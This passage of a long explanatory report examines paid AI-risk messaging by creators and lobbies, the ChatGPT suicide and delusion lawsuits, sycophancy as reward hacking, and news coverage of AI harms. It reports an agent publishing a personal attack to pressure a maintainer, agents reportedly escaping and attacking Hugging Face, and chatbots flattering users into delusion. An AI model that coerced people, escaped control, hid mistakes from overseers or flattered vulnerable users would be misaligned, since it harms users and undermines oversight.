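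The reply is that real agents have since done harmful things that nobody asked them to do. Lynch and colleagues cite a case in which a volunteer software maintainer rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Later in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. After that, critics could no longer dismiss harmful behaviour by agents as confined to invented companies.

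These incidents support the general concern behind the experiment better than they support Spartz's title. The attack on the volunteer resembles blackmail because the agent used his reputation to pressure him, but it was trying to get its code accepted, not to save itself. As reported, the OpenAI agents weren't resisting a shutdown either. Lynch had found in 2025 that a conflict over goals was enough to produce harmful behaviour, even when nobody threatened to replace the model. A viewer who learned from the video that AI turns dangerous when someone tries to switch it off would not have been warned about cases like these.

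Events in 2026 also can't make the 2025 prompts neutral. Spartz could have kept his explanations of reward hacking and instrumental convergence and added one sentence about the forced choice. He could also have told viewers what to do. He ends the video by mocking AI companies for relying on weaker models to catch stronger ones, and offers no alternative. Three months earlier, in a joking digest, Harvey had advised limiting what agents can see and do without supervision. That advice would have been more useful to anyone about to give an agent access to their email.

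## Who pays creators to talk about AI risk

Drew Spartz spent about $100,000 making the videos on Species, the channel that put "murder" in a title. He gave that figure to Chen and Abramovitch for their 2025 analysis, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* Species can cover some of its costs from its earnings. Many other creators take money from organisations that want the public to hear a particular message about AI. Some of these organisations warn of extinction, while others receive money from the technology industry and want Americans to worry about China.

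According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the AI safety movement's wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and only recently turned to social media.

### What the safety groups pay for

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and the first months of 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, Hank Green's popular science series, drew 1.8 million. Each video got roughly 200 times as many views as ControlAI's own channel had in over a year. Neither video's price is given, so it's hard to judge whether they were good value.

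In its impact report for December 2024 to January 2026, ControlAI (2026) counts 14 videos made with creators who together have more than 20 million subscribers. The subscriber total is an upper limit on the potential audience, since one person can subscribe to several channels and most subscribers skip most videos. ControlAI also counts more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers, sent by some 30,000 people, or about five each.

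Those messages show that some people acted, but may not have changed many lawmakers' minds. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers directly won over five to ten members of Parliament. ControlAI had more than 110 supporters in Parliament and had won over most of them in other ways, mainly by briefing them in person.

The Future of Life Institute launched an accelerator for digital media in 2025. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects and, according to its application form, planned to spend $100,000 a month. One recipient is Siliconversations, a YouTube channel about AI safety, according to *What’s going on in video in AI Safety these days?* (2025), a list compiled for people in the field.

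The institute also runs a far more expensive campaign, Protect What's Human, with up to $8 million for its first phase. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary hostile to both sides' campaigns, gives the fullest description and reports that most of the early money went on advertising in five American states. A public relations firm, People First, also recruits builders, teachers, parents and veterans to make posts. They follow a common framework, revise their drafts and get paid within 10 to 15 working days, however few followers they have.

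Two of the campaign's main adverts show children on bicycles, a farmer and a carpenter, with almost no technology. Both end with the message that human intelligence matters most. Maria, the illustrator worried about her commissions, would recognise her concern in them. Tom, the programmer worried about systems that resist correction, would find nothing about what causes the danger he fears or how it would happen, although the institute that paid for the adverts shares his fear.

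The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and ended with the event in Berkeley where Spartz and Ladish spoke. The fellows included former climate activists and a recent convert from BookTok, the part of TikTok devoted to books. During the programme, 60% of their output had to concern AI's effects on society. Automation at work counted as well as catastrophe, so fellows didn't have to mention extinction. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly covers AI's effects on jobs. About 70% of her audience are women, many of them in East Africa and the African diaspora, and she thinks they might not otherwise hear from the AI risk community.

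### What the industry's groups pay for

The best-documented campaign on the other side is linked to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It launched in August 2025 with $100 million and the backing of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, as Fortune (2025) reported. It promised to oppose policies that hold back innovation or "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Donations and pledges have since passed $140 million. Most of that money was never meant for influencers, so the total isn't comparable to the Future of Life Institute's $100,000 a month. OpenAI told WIRED that the company has no organisational tie to the super PAC and has given it no money.

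Leading the Future funds a nonprofit called Build American AI. In April 2026 a marketing agency, SM4, began offering influencers $5,000 per video to promote the nonprofit's message. It approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who specialises in paid political influence online, and she exposed the campaign in WIRED in May. Lorenz is not an ally of the safety groups either, and later accused Jacob Coxon of "fomenting fear".

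The campaign encouraged creators to promote American AI and discuss how China's progress could endanger US jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. The brief included sample scripts, one of which ended with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!", as quoted in the newsletter essay *The Influence Machine*. The agency wanted creators with left-of-centre audiences, especially women who post about lifestyle and family. A Republican operative replied when Lorenz asked Build American AI for comment.

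Huxiu also reports that the scripts warned that safety regulation would make America lose the race. Other accounts of the brief mention only China, not regulation, so Huxiu may have attributed the super PAC's wider political positions to the scripts.

These videos are also about AI risk, and they offer a fairly complete threat model. In them, China threatens American workers by taking the lead in technology, and the remedy is faster progress in the US. Tom would think faster progress increases the danger he is worried about.

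| Programme | Money reported | What creators had to do | Main message |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's sponsored videos | No price given | On SciShow, send viewers to its campaign page | Superintelligence could cause extinction and should be prohibited |
| Future of Life Institute accelerator | $100,000 a month planned | Make content about AI safety | Varies by project |
| Protect What's Human | Up to $8 million, including television | Follow a framework and accept revisions | People matter more than machines |
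| Frame Fellowship | No sum given | Devote 60% of output to AI and society | Varies by creator |
| Build American AI | $5,000 per video | Follow a brief with sample scripts | China's AI threatens Americans |

### Scripts and disclosure

Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist who judges scientific claims on YouTube, described one offer in a video on 5 September 2026. According to Huxiu, a lobbying group that wouldn't name its funders offered her a high fee to present AI as about to destroy humanity. The group had already written the script, chosen the papers she would cite and decided how frightened she should look. She refused. She also said that other groups pay creators to be optimistic about AI in the same way, and that creators disclose very few of these deals. She has firsthand knowledge of her own offer, but the total number of deals is hard to count because both parties keep them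 quiet.

In *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"*, the physics blogger 4gravitons (2026) thinks the offer merely went to the wrong person. The blogger attributes it to philanthropists in effective altruism and compares it to the grants that pay for children's programmes on American public television. Such a grant would be normal for YouTubers who teach what is already known, but Hossenfelder's followers want her own verdict, which a sponsor can't supply.

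The distinction is useful, but the comparison makes the offer look better than it is. People who build AI disagree about whether it could kill everyone, so a finished script on that question is more like an opinion column than a spelling lesson. The group also wouldn't name its funders even to Hossenfelder, whereas public television names its donors on screen.

Hank Green's deal with ControlAI was open enough for critics to attack it. In fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), the writer complains that ControlAI financed the whole SciShow episode, "We've Lost Control of AI", and didn't just buy an advert in the middle of a video the channel would have made anyway. The episode also cites the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority. Green read it out almost word for word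 but dropped "extinction". (The writer is wrong to deny that several Nobel laureates signed it, since Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis both did.)

fromjason.xyz suspects that the omission was meant to worry viewers just enough to click through to ControlAI, whose page uses the word three times. It could also mean that Green had a say in the script. ControlAI prides itself on telling people about extinction "without mincing words", so a sponsor in full control would probably have kept the most important one. Green told reporters that he leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he also said he didn't know. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype, Senator Bernie Sanders and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who follows all his work has heard a real argument. Someone who saw only the SciShow episode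 got the sponsored side of it, without the word that explains why the sponsor was paying.

Viewers of a Build American AI video would have seen a lifestyle creator sharing what looked like a personal opinion, with no mention of who paid for it. A sponsorship label would have given them a reason to check whether the claims about China were true.

Payment probably affects who talks about AI as well as what they say. Safety groups mostly approach science educators and people who already post about the technology. A creator who agrees with a sponsor can express its views without being told to, so a sponsored video that matches those views is weak evidence that the money changed the creator's mind. Researchers could learn more by comparing each Frame Fellowship participant's videos from before, during and after the eight weeks, to see whether they keep covering AI, or keep expressing a particular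 view of it, once the requirement ends.

Viewers can fund a show, though much of the money may come from one person. Doom Debates' *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk* lists 78 viewers who donated. One of them gave $200,000, which is between half and three quarters of the total.

### What a minute of attention costs

Austin Chen runs Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety projects including videos, and Marcus Abramovitch helps decide where some of its money goes. They wanted a measure like those that global health charities use to compare treatments. Theirs is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

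views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. Audience quality is 1 for an average person and higher for someone with more influence. Fidelity is how well the video conveys something important, on a scale where the average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber, scores 1. Alignment is how closely the message matches the funder's own values, from 1 for a full match to −1 for the exact opposite, and does not refer here to the alignment of AI systems.

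Miles's channel shows how much the weights matter. Chen and Abramovitch estimated that it cost $1 million over ten years and gained 31.6 million viewer-minutes, or about 32 per dollar. They gave his audience a weight of 12, partly because several people told them his videos had led them into AI safety careers. With the maximum score for his message, the weighted figure is about 380 minutes per dollar.

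They concluded that good channels produce roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with about 8 from paying YouTube to promote a video and 24 from a Super Bowl advert. The YouTube figure has no quality weight, so the comparison favours the creators. On raw minutes, Miles's channel beats paid promotion by about four to one, which is still a good result but much smaller than nearly fifty to one.

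Errors in the data can matter even more. One creator replied that the analysis had undercounted his short videos' viewing time about tenfold and listed his grant at three times its actual size, and that the correct score was 389 per dollar, not 18. He also thought its assumption that people watch a third of a podcast was too high, because viewers of his own most popular podcasts watched about 12%.

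The figures also change as a video ages. The 80,000 Hours documentary cost about $126,000, including staff time. The organisation later reported about 1.4 million hours of viewing, which would be around 670 raw minutes per dollar if the documentary had no further costs.

Funders have used such numbers anyway. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, an early plan for a three-month programme with 20 fellows, advertised "attention arbitrage" at about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. Mox, a venue for such projects, later helped put on the shorter and smaller Frame Fellowship. To match the plan's rate, each of Build American AI's $5,000 videos would need 600,000 minutes of viewing, or 600,000 complete viewings if it were a minute long.

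### Why watch time doesn't measure learning

Viewing time measures exposure. A minute counts the same whether the viewer is taking notes or cooking dinner, and whether or not she already knew the idea. A clear explanation can score worse than a muddled one that takes twice as long.

The streamer Asmongold followed Spartz's video closely but came away with a muddled version of its main argument, and his viewing would still have counted in full.

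The fidelity weight is supposed to capture what viewers learned, but it comes from the judgement of people who already understand the argument. To find out, someone would have to ask viewers, ideally again a month later, and compare their answers with those of people who watched something else. A funder would learn more about viewers' understanding from even a small study of this kind than from another million views.

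### Is public fear bought?

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk. She traces more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors linked to effective altruism. As evidence that "propaganda money" had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

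AI safety donors do fund persuasion, but they also fund research. The poll can't show that any of this money changed public opinion, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides how much these donors spend there. The Future of Life Institute's accelerator was less than a year old when Sacks made the accusation.

Open Philanthropy, the largest of these funders, replied that it supports nonpartisan work on AI's risks and also sees enormous potential in the technology. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a better answer. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. His claim fits the Free Systems sample, in which existential risk had only about 2% of views. Adelstein added that a risk doesn't become less serious because some rich people believe in it.

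Adelstein's answer is less convincing for a campaign like Protect What's Human, which talks about work and family. Sacks could argue that safety donors have learned to fund adverts that appeal to fears people already have. But he would need evidence that the adverts increased those fears, and he has his own stake in the argument because he has since launched a super PAC on AI.

Carl Brown, creator of the YouTube series Internet of Bugs, makes nearly the opposite accusation. ControlAI invited him to collaborate, and after looking into the group he said it seemed to act as "a propaganda arm of the AI industry". Critics like Brown suspect that talk of extinction helps large companies obtain rules that would shut out smaller competitors. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with ControlAI's call for a ban on superintelligence, which the leading companies are racing to build. Daniel Kokotajlo,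 who used to work at OpenAI, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help the AI companies, but he concedes "a real risk" that many advocates are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt those companies.

Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit that works on fairness and accountability, told the Inquirer that money pouring into the two camps has polarised the field. She argues that policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or resist, when they should pay more attention to what AI is already doing to people's civil rights.

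ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, justifies the spending by citing a "massive awareness gap" about extinction, which doesn't answer Hickok. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute comes closer to answering her. He says AI is the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders are fighting for the same thing, and cites a declaration backed by trade unions and a conservative think tank. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) also lists Hickok's centre, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute as signatories. She evidently shares some of their demands, such as holding AI companies accountable. Her complaint about attention still stands, because a group can sign a statement on accountability and then spend its video budget on extinction.

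## How chatbot deaths and delusions became part of AI safety

On 26 August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Their son had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after confiding in ChatGPT for months. No safety group had to pay creators to spread the story. Within weeks, people who warn about extinction were citing it, and by October 2026 eight American states were suing OpenAI over suicide, delusions and runaway AI agents in the same documents. (In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any time. Many other countries have similar lines.)

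### The Raine case

In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers say Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They say his daily use rose from under an hour in December to nearly four hours by March. They allege that GPT-4o, the model he was using, validated his despair, drew him away from his family and gave him information that helped him end his life.

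The lawyers blame OpenAI's decisions about how the model should behave. In 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, just before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to let users feel heard, point them to crisis services and not "change or quit the conversation". The new rule may have been meant to help, since a flat refusal can leave someone in crisis feeling more alone, but the lawyers say OpenAI adopted it to keep people talking.

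OpenAI responded in November 2025 that the death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. Metz reported for Bloomberg that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of finding fault with everyone else, including Adam.

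The 100 reminders don't prove much, because they would have been a small part of what Adam read over several months. By the lawyers' count, he sent more than 300 messages in a single day towards the end. On the day the family sued, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". A chatbot could therefore recommend a crisis line early on and still give a dangerous answer weeks later.

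Seven more suits followed that November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. On 3 February 2026, a judge signed the California Superior Court's *Order Re* Petition for Coordination (2026), which grouped the Raine case with others so that one court could manage them. The group had twelve cases at first and 33 by December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

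The two sides are still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service, which would protect the company from product liability law's stricter standards. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December, describes families still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. Newsletter writers and video makers who present the case as proof of what ChatGPT did are therefore relying on allegations, though OpenAI's admission about long conversations supports some of these.

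### "AI psychosis"

The phrase "AI psychosis" spread in the summer of 2025, when newspapers reported on people who, after long conversations with a chatbot, came to believe that they had made a great discovery or that the chatbot was conscious. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman used the phrase that August when he warned about such reports.

In 2023, before there were many cases to study, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in an editorial whether chatbots could set off delusions in people prone to psychosis. In 2025, Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London collected cases, mostly from press reports, and found delusions but little sign of the hallucinations and disordered thinking that often accompany them in psychotic illness. "AI-associated delusions" would therefore be a more accurate term than "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis.

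Three lawsuits show that the popular phrase covers cases that differ in who was at risk and what part the chatbot allegedly played. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, say ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and directed them at her before he killed her and himself, as Fortune (2025) reported. A man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT deepened delusions he already had, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. In the third case, a woman says the chatbot fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her while he used it to harass her.

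### How common is it?

The best-known figures come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that in a given week 0.07% of its active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so those percentages come to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

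These are counts of ChatGPT users in distress, not of people ChatGPT has harmed. About one in twenty American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will include many people who have done so. ChatGPT may help some of them. OpenAI also had to guess who was in distress from what people typed, and it has an interest in the answer.

A study from Anthropic comes closer to measuring what the chatbot does. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned shortly afterwards, and his colleagues used an AI model to sort 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's sense of reality in about one conversation in 1,300. The researchers assessed only the text and didn't follow the users to see what they later believed or did.

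Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found a few dozen whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, often by reinforcing delusions. That is probably an undercount, because doctors who never asked about chatbots would have had nothing to record. The patients were already receiving psychiatric care, so the study can't show how often chatbot users without a previous illness develop delusions.

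### Do chatbots cause it?

A person who is becoming manic often sleeps less, talks more and has grand ideas. If he also spends nine hours a night talking to a chatbot, his illness could just as easily be the cause of those conversations as the result. Psychiatrists have long seen patients with delusions about radios, televisions or implanted chips, but few think radio causes psychosis.

But a chatbot, unlike a radio, can respond to a man's suspicion about his neighbours, agree with it and suggest what else might fit. OpenAI's point about Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts is relevant to what caused his death, but a chatbot can still make someone who is already ill or vulnerable worse.

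Experiments have covered only parts of the question. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks as they used ChatGPT, and those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation, not how long people talked, so loneliness may have led people to talk more. It would be unethical to test whether a flattering chatbot causes delusions by assigning one to people with a history of psychosis.

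OpenAI could learn more from its own records about whether flattery made vulnerable users' beliefs more extreme. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o much more flattering, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. Comparing the same users' conversations before, during and after that period would give at least some idea of the effect. Outsiders don't have the data to do this.

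### From approval to agreement

That update also shows how these cases relate to alignment. In training, people often rate a chatbot's answers by choosing the better of two. Suppose a woman asks whether her plan for a café will work. One answer praises the plan, and the other points out that she hasn't budgeted for rent. If people choose the praise a little too often, a model trained on many such choices will learn to praise.

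In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested five leading chatbots and found sycophancy in all of them. They also found that people, and the automated graders trained on people's choices, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its update, saying it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

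Adam Raine died two weeks before the update, so it can't have affected him. His parents' lawyers allege that GPT-4o had been sycophantic since its launch almost a year earlier.

A chatbot writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, so once it has agreed with the lonely man that his neighbours are sending coded signals, its later replies are more likely to treat the signals as real. The man asks what the signals mean, and the chatbot suggests a meaning. After two hundred messages, neither of them has given him a reason to doubt that the signals are real.

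Some experimental evidence supports this step, though it comes from much milder situations. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford had people talk to either a flattering chatbot or a more neutral one about a personal conflict. The flattered group became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated the chatbot's answers as better. Sharma's study of Claude also found that users rated conversations higher when they had more potential to undermine the users' judgement. A company that trains on such ratings will reinforce behaviour it should remove.

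This is an alignment failure, and an example of the reward hacking that Drew Spartz explained in his video. The developer wants a helpful assistant but measures approval, so it gets a system that is good at winning approval. Researchers worry that if a much more capable system were trained the same way and rewarded for results that look good, it could earn the reward by hiding its mistakes from the people checking its work.

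According to Edelson PC's complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on handling self-harm when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% when they used whole conversations. The second set of tests may have been harder in other ways. Even so, a company that relied on the first score would have been much too confident that the model was safe for a boy who talked to it for hours.

### Where the connection ends

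A sycophantic chatbot can harm people without a plan, access to computers or any resistance to correction. OpenAI noticed that its April update was too flattering and withdrew it within days. In a loss-of-control scenario, the developer fails to withdraw the system.

The boundary is less clear than it sounds, because people can keep a system running even if it does nothing to preserve itself. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many attached users complained that the company quickly restored access for paying customers, although it could have kept the model switched off at any point. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

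A court can also step in, as Judge Harold Kahn did in the harassment case when he ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Such an order works because the company controls the account and obeys the judge. It wouldn't stop an agent that had copied itself to machines its developer couldn't reach.

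The table compares some common proposals.

| Measure | Protecting a vulnerable user | Preventing loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks and parental controls | Can help minors, but not adults | No help |
| Locking an account | Helps once someone has identified the danger | Helps only while the developer still controls the system |
| Less training on users' approval | Reduces flattery | Removes one cause of misalignment and leaves others |
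| Tests before release | Help if they include long conversations | Help if they cover agents, and if models don't behave better when tested |
| Liability | Compensates families and gives companies a reason to be careful | Encourages caution beforehand, but is useless after an extinction |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Helps expose ignored warnings | Helps expose ignored warnings |

Several of these measures help with both dangers, but parental controls, the measure parents are most likely to hear about, do not. OpenAI announced them soon after the Raines sued, but they wouldn't cover most of the early cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion describing eight suits, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

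### A warning or a business decision?

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, linked chatbot deaths to catastrophic AI risk most directly. He told the Guardian in September 2025 that OpenAI had not intended ChatGPT to behave as it did with Adam Raine. He saw the case as an early form of a problem that would become catastrophic as AI grew more intelligent.

The family's lawyers argue almost the opposite, that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" and the death was the predictable result of deliberate choices. They point out that OpenAI had the model refuse requests for copyrighted material outright, but only take extra care with requests about suicide. If they are right, a stricter rule could have prevented the harm, and the case is mainly about OpenAI's priorities.

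Each side has a reason to prefer its version. Soares argues that developers can't control what they build, so the behaviour supports his case only if it was unintended. A jury is more likely to hold OpenAI responsible if the lawyers can show that the company knew what it was doing.

Soares and the lawyers may both be partly right. OpenAI could have chosen to train for approval and to keep conversations going without wanting any user to die. The failure of safeguards in long conversations fits Soares's account best, since OpenAI had told the model to point people to help and the model reportedly stopped doing so reliably. The rule against ending the conversation fits the lawyers' account, since OpenAI wrote it. A creator could explain this difference in ten minutes, and the explanation would teach viewers more about alignment than either account alone.

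### How newsletters and legal writers handled it

Zvi Mowshowitz connected chatbot harms to AI safety through sycophancy. In April 2025, months before the Raine lawsuit, he called GPT-4o an "absurd sycophant" in the title of a newsletter post. He treated the model's sycophancy as an alignment failure with lessons for more capable models. A reader who later heard about the Raine case would already have had sycophancy as an explanation.

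Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet with its own newsletter, covered harm to chatbot users and the danger of rogue agents together without connecting them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October. The states' examples of harm include suicide, delusions, and bad medical and tax advice. The states also cite "rogue" agents, with the attack on Hugging Face as evidence, and Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

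A legal argument connects these harms. The states say that OpenAI told people its products were safe when they weren't, which applies to both a flattering chatbot and a hacking agent. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also cite sycophancy, as evidence that OpenAI manipulates people to keep them using ChatGPT. Readers get an accurate account of the lawsuits and could reasonably conclude that both dangers come from a dishonest company. But they wouldn't learn that training a model on people's approval can make it sycophantic even if the company is honest.

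The states' suits are largely about what ChatGPT does to children, but they also accuse OpenAI of breaking a pledge to devote more computing power to safety. The pledge is presumably the company's 2023 promise to use a fifth of its computing power for alignment research on controlling superintelligence.

The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, treats the cases only as litigation over what AI systems write. Its post gives readers the court order and the families' motion, with a warning that the motion is "a partisan presentation". Someone who read only this post would learn about product liability but nothing about loss of control, which is reasonable for a legal blog.

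The word "safety" makes these approaches easy to confuse. Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the families, lists "AI Safety" first among its issues on the page announcing its October lawsuits (Tech Justice Law, 2026). A product lawyer considers a chatbot safe if it doesn't injure its user, but an alignment researcher might call the same chatbot unsafe because nobody knows what it would do with more power.

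Nobody appears to have counted how often newsletters or videos join these dangers.

### What people searched for

Search data suggest that the deaths caught the public's attention in a way that the risk of extinction had not. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) uses Google Trends to compare worldwide searches for three phrases between August 2021 and September 2025.

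| Phrase | What happened to searches |
|---|---|
| "AI extinction" | Stayed very low, with a peak in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement |
| "AI suicide" | Rose with news of three deaths, in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, the last being Adam Raine's |
| "AI regulation" | Stayed near zero until the suicide stories of late August 2025, then rose |

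The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park had little effect on searches for "AI extinction". Those searches had a second, smaller peak in August 2025, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to the much larger rise in searches for "AI suicide".

They conclude that campaigners should begin with harms people can picture in their own lives. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI, so the finding supports their own strategy. It is also consistent with their separate test, in which messages about children did far better than messages about extinction.

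The searches can't show that Adam Raine's death made people want regulation. Someone may have typed "AI regulation" because of the lawsuit, or because part of the European Union's AI Act had taken effect that month and their employer had to comply with it. Google Trends measures a search's relative popularity, not how many people made it, who they were or why they searched. It would help to compare searches for an unrelated phrase, such as "AI pictures", over the same weeks. If those rose too, people may just have been searching more for everything to do with AI.

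The dates also don't quite fit. Trippenbach and colleagues place the second peak for "AI extinction" in mid-August, but the Raines sued on August 26. Either the date given for the peak is imprecise or something else had already started the rise.

The choice of search phrases matters too, because a frightened person is more likely to type "will AI kill us" than the more academic "AI extinction". Searches also measure curiosity at most. People look up a death because it is in the news, and many forget about it a week later. The paper calls its search data illustrative and notes that search patterns are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting action.

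The data also end a year before Jacob Coxon resigned, so the claim that the public ignores extinction needs checking against data from autumn 2026.

### What the merger teaches

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about chatbots will lead to rules that also guard against catastrophe. A government that requires independent audits because of suicides could later use the same auditors to check whether a model resists correction. They compare this to environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about issues such as air quality and wildlife. But they acknowledge that the comparison is not a prediction, and that politicians might stop at age limits or parental controls.

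Some evidence supports each outcome. The parental controls that OpenAI quickly announced are the kind of narrow fix they feared. Iowa's suit, which is mostly about consumers and children, also includes a broader claim about autonomous agents. But the attack on Hugging Face gave Iowa a reason to add that claim whether or not any teenager had died, so it's weak evidence that concern about one danger spread to the other.

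The Raine case's effect on public understanding of AI is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have asked people what they learned from it. The case can teach the important truth that a company can train a system to please people and get one that harms them. Alignment researchers had struggled for years to find an example that didn't rely on a thought experiment about paperclips or a scenario with a fictional executive. This one involves a product that hundreds of millions of people use, and it can be explained in about a minute.

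Most people probably hear a shorter version, in which a chatbot encouraged a boy to die because a company wanted him to keep typing. The obvious remedy is then to keep children away from chatbots. This version leaves out how training produced the behaviour, and without that the case is about child safety and corporate greed. Those are serious subjects, but a parent who has followed every hearing could still not know why Tom, the programmer, worries about a system that no child will ever talk to.

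A creator can keep the connection between the chatbot and the systems researchers fear by explaining that people's own ratings reward agreement, since this is what the two have in common. The creator can also show why those systems would be worse by mentioning that OpenAI could still withdraw the chatbot's model when it went wrong.

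## Where news coverage merges AI safety with AI ethics

Researchers have sorted thousands of press articles by the danger they describe, which nobody has yet done for AI newsletters. They found that journalists write mostly about misuse and AI ethics topics, and fairly little about extinction. But some of the researchers' categories mix safety with ethics, so part of the overlap comes from how they categorized the articles.

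For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that contained any of 41 keywords, such as "chatbot" or "facial recognition". Most were behind paywalls or dead links, which left 42,853 articles from 168 news sites in 27 countries. They used GPT-4o to summarize each harm in an article in one sentence, which gave them 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

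The table gives the share of those 16,312 articles that mentioned each kind of harm. One article could count towards several.

| Category | What it includes | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, fraud, election lies | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, biased decisions, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, emotional harm, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Deepfake pornography, hate speech, help with weapons | 8.3% |
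| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining | 1.9% |

Existential risk therefore appears in about one in fourteen of the articles that mention any harm, and in a little under 3% of all 42,853 articles. That is not far from its 2% share of views in the Free Systems video sample, but the comparison is loose. An article counted if even one sentence was about extinction, whereas the video researchers sorted each video by its topic.

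The ranking also omits six of the twelve broad categories that Allaham and colleagues started with. They dropped these six, which held about a third of all the harms, because GPT-4o missed too many of the cases that people had identified. One of the six, covering malfunctions and unsafe automation, was twice the size of the cognitive category, and another was called "ethical risks". Existential risk, fifth of the six categories in the ranking, was ninth of the original twelve by number of harms.

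### How a category can mix safety and ethics

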